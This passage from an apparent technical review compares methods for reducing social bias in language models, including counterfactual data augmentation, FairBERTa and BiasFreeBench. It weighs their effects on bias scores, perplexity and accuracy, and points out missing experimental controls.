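| Association test, race | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| Association test, religion | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

The bias results are almost identical with and without the swaps, and perplexity rises in both cases. The simplest explanation is that further training on Wikipedia caused most of these changes, including the apparent improvements for race and religion. Extra dropout could coincidentally have had the same effects as swapping, and a run with ordinary dropout would rule that out.

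Meade and colleagues suggest that the additional training on Wikipedia explains BERT's lower pseudo-perplexity. Yang and colleagues attribute the same advantage to extra data, and it is plausible here because WikiText-2 also comes from Wikipedia. But GPT-2's perplexity rose after training on the same source, so training on text similar to the test set doesn't guarantee lower perplexity.

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* reports a cleaner control for models trained from scratch. Its researchers paid crowdworkers to rewrite about 98,000 passages, changing the gender, race or age of people mentioned in them, and trained a model on the pairs to automate the rewriting. They then trained one copy of RoBERTa on a 16-gigabyte corpus and another, FairBERTa, on a rewritten version of the same size.

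Rewriting reduced the share of tests that detected gender bias from 36.1% to 19.9% on HolisticBias, a set of template sentences. On another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotypes about age rose from 50.6% to 63.2%. The rewriting did not measurably reduce accuracy, which averaged 83.26 for RoBERTa and 83.32 for FairBERTa on six language tasks. Fine-tuning the models on rewritten task data instead of the original lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

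Two other studies use related controls. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* replaces people's names with names of the same, the opposite or a random gender, and finds that random replacement helps most. In machine translation, *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) trains on machine-translated sentences with and without swapped genders, which separates the effect of the swaps from the effect of training on machine-translated text.

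None of these controls measures GPT-2's held-out perplexity after ordinary further training on the same sentences with and without swaps. That comparison would directly test how much of CDA's 17% increase in perplexity comes from debiasing.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He et al., 2025) compares four prompting methods with four training methods on newer chat models. The prompting methods include warning the model about bias, asking it to review its answer and telling it to reason step by step. The training methods include supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the task vector method, which involves training a biased model and subtracting its weight changes from the original model.

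They tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as which of two people is productive. The six models that received both treatments averaged 68% to 92% unbiased answers with prompting and 44% to 76% with training. Prompting also had the higher average for every model in a test of longer conversations.

The score counts both anti-stereotypical answers and refusals to choose as unbiased. A model that always picked the anti-stereotypical person would therefore score 100%, while one that chose between the two people at random would score 50%. The first model treats the groups unequally, so a higher score doesn't always mean more equal treatment.

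Xu, He and colleagues don't report perplexity. They tested the trained models for lost abilities, but not the prompting methods. Fine-tuning and DPO changed accuracy very little, while task vectors reduced accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, by 11 to 23 percentage points. One prompting method, which asks the model to rewrite the question first, sometimes changed the question's meaning.

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) try to make counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) less harmful. They argue that crude swaps produce text unlike the model's original training data. They use Llama 3 8B to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the sentences whose meaning is most uncertain under the smaller target model. They compare this method with ordinary CDA, self-debiasing and projection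 methods on BERT and GPT-2, and measure quality with StereoSet's language-modelling score.

Parihar and colleagues report that the method reduces bias more than ordinary CDA and preserves language ability. But the rewritten sentences also contain new text from a much larger model, and self-debiasing uses no such text. Their baselines don't include a model trained on the same news sentences without swaps, or one trained on Llama's rewrites of the unswapped originals, so the improvement could come from the richer text, the debiasing or both.
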